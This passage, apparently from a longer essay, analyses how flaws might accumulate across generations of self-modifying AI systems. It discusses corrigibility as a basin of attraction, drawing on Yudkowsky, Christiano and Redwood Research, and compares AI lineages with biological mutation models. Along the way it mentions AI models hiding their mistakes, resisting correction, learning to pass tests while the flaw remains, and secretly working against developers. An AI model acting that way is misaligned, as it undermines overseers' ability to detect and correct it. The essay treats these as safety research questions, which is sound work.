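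A count of flaws also doesn't measure how serious they are. A thousand strange turns of phrase matter less than one flaw that makes a model conceal its mistakes. The same flaw may also do more damage in a more capable system. If the harm per flaw grew by 10 per cent per generation, total harm would double in a little over seven generations, even if the number of flaws stayed constant.

### One failure in a long chain

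A related argument concerns failures so serious that one is enough, so it applies even if harms do not add up. If each redesign has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting a system's goals beyond repair, the chance that the goals survive is 90 per cent after ten redesigns, 37 per cent after 100 and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this reasoning to set a standard for AI systems that modify themselves. In the 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he wrote that no step of self-modification should carry a significant "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophe, meaning a new risk that remains even if every earlier step went well.

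Yudkowsky concluded that testing was unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe. Even a test large enough to reveal rare failures is reliable only if its cases resemble later ones. He proposed something closer to mathematical proof, because a proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many steps it has. The paper the post introduced studied agents that approve only successors with the same goals. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this setup was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that extending it to agents that reason with probabilities remained an open problem.

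The figure of 37 per cent holds only if failures at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that the method of redesign has a 1 per cent chance of being fundamentally unsound, and that a sound method never fails. The chance of survival is then 99 per cent after any number of steps. Early success would also be evidence that the method is sound, whereas if failures are independent, it doesn't change the chance that the next step fails.

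Falling risk has a similar effect. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent at the first step and falls tenfold at each later step, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1 per cent. Developers can also recover from failures they notice in time. If the risk stays at 1 per cent per step but they catch nine out of ten failures and restore the previous version, the remaining risk is 0.1 per cent per step, and the chance of survival after 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

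Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that the relevant number of self-modifications is at most in the tens, not the billions that writers on the subject had talked about. Ten changes that each make AI research 30 per cent more efficient multiply efficiency by almost 14, and by then the lineage's new abilities have made the earlier safety work obsolete. Each change may consist of many smaller ones, but developers can test them as a package, and failures of related changes are highly correlated.

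Christiano also argued that dangerous bugs are unusual, because they must subtly change what a program aims for while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. This argument is more convincing for handwritten code than for trained models. A slightly wrong reward signal changes what a model learns to aim for and can leave nearly everything else intact, as happened with the goblins.

The small number of model generations weakens the biological comparison more than the worry about AI. Ratchets and drift often need hundreds or thousands of generations to do noticeable damage, and no line of released models has had nearly that many. But if each generation added 20 lasting flaws, ten generations would add 200. Agents that edit their own instructions can also go through many more generations than the models they run on.

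### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

Christiano replied more fundamentally in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls a system corrigible if it helps people to find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted goal would persist or drift further. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want the next version to match them more closely.

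Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, as long as the first system was close enough. Good behaviour would have a basin of attraction, a region from which a system moves back towards the same state after a small disturbance. Christiano compares such a lineage to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, so that a misstep does little harm.

In the removal model, if each generation corrects half of the inherited error and adds one unit of new error, the total settles at two units. Corrigibility matters because corrigible systems help correct their own errors, which keeps the corrected fraction, r, high.

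A basin also has an edge, a number of flaws beyond which a lineage cannot recover. Suppose that flaws damage the ability to repair, so that the share removed falls faster with the number of flaws L than in the earlier example, according to r0/(1 + (L/K)²). With r0 = 0.2, K = 500 and 20 new flaws per generation, a lineage with fewer than about 2,400 flaws returns to a steady level of about 104, while one with more accumulates flaws forever. Until a lineage reached the edge, it would look like one that could recover.

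Christiano described his argument as informal. He granted that some small changes could push a system out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training would not by itself keep a system reliable in unfamiliar situations.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an online essay, focuses on those situations. It compares AI development to building a new type of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders will soon fix every leak they can see, but whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on how well they understand the difference between the lake and the ocean. The storm corresponds to an AI system having learned from years of research, redesigned itself and thought about its own goals.

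According to the essay, developers will run out of problems they can detect before they fix the most important ones. Retraining a model on examples of its bad behaviour may even make matters worse, because the model can learn to pass the test while the cause remains, which would remove the evidence of the flaw. An AI helping with the repairs would face the same difficulty, since it too has to guess how it would behave under conditions it has never encountered.

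The two positions are compatible if they concern different flaws. The removal rate could be high for visible flaws and close to zero for those that appear only in new conditions, as in the example with one invisible flaw per generation. The essay goes further and calls failure "near guaranteed", an estimate that comes from imagining ways a system could pass every test and still go wrong. The essay itself says this method could be biased in either direction.

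Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more hopeful. The AI safety organisation thinks a basin of this kind probably exists but may be very hard to reach. The first systems in it would need good judgement as well as corrigibility, because nobody could properly check their work on the next generation. The post tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. This assumes that the first systems are not secretly working against their developers, a problem the post treats separately.

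Repairing a mistake also requires surviving it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists in most fields correct errors when later experiments fail. But the first clear sign that a safety assessment was too optimistic could be a catastrophe.

Researchers have started to work out how to build corrigible systems. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method for converting nearly any goal into one that accepts corrections, without loss of performance. The method addresses the resistance to correction that a partly learned goal can produce, but people would still have to notice what needs correcting.

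### Which biological conditions hold for AI lineages

Many of the conditions that the biological results depend on do not hold for AI lineages. Some of these differences protect the lineages, and some expose them to different kinds of decay.

| Condition in the biological models | Does it hold for AI lineages? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copying introduces errors | No | Computers copy files almost perfectly; new flaws come from redesign |
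| Changes are small, random and independent | Mostly no | Developers and AI systems choose changes on purpose, and one misunderstanding can cause many flaws |
| Most changes that matter are harmful | Unclear | Deliberate changes often raise test scores, but their effect on untested behaviour is unknown |
| Offspring inherit everything from one parent | No | New base models start afresh, and lineages share code, data and sometimes weights |
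| Reversals are very rare | No | Developers can undo an edit or retrain a model, if they know about the flaw |
| Nothing can restore the best class once it is lost | No, if developers keep old versions | Restoring one can sacrifice later gains, and someone must know which version is clean |
| Chance affects which variants survive | Yes, for small differences | Noise in test scores acts like genetic drift; larger tests reduce it |
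| Every harmful change lowers fitness | No | Tests miss some flaws and reward others, so selection may ignore or spread them |
| Harmful changes spread together with improvements | Yes | A new version combines many changes, and developers often accept or reject it as a whole |
| The rate of harmful changes is constant | No | Better systems may make fewer mistakes, but faster research makes more changes |
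| The environment stays the same | No | New uses and greater capability can make a harmless flaw dangerous |
| Decline shrinks the population, which speeds up the decline | Usually no | People decide how many copies to run and can step in, unlike in Hintze's isolated populations |
| The process runs for hundreds or thousands of generations | Not for released models | Automated searches and self-editing agents can go through generations much faster |
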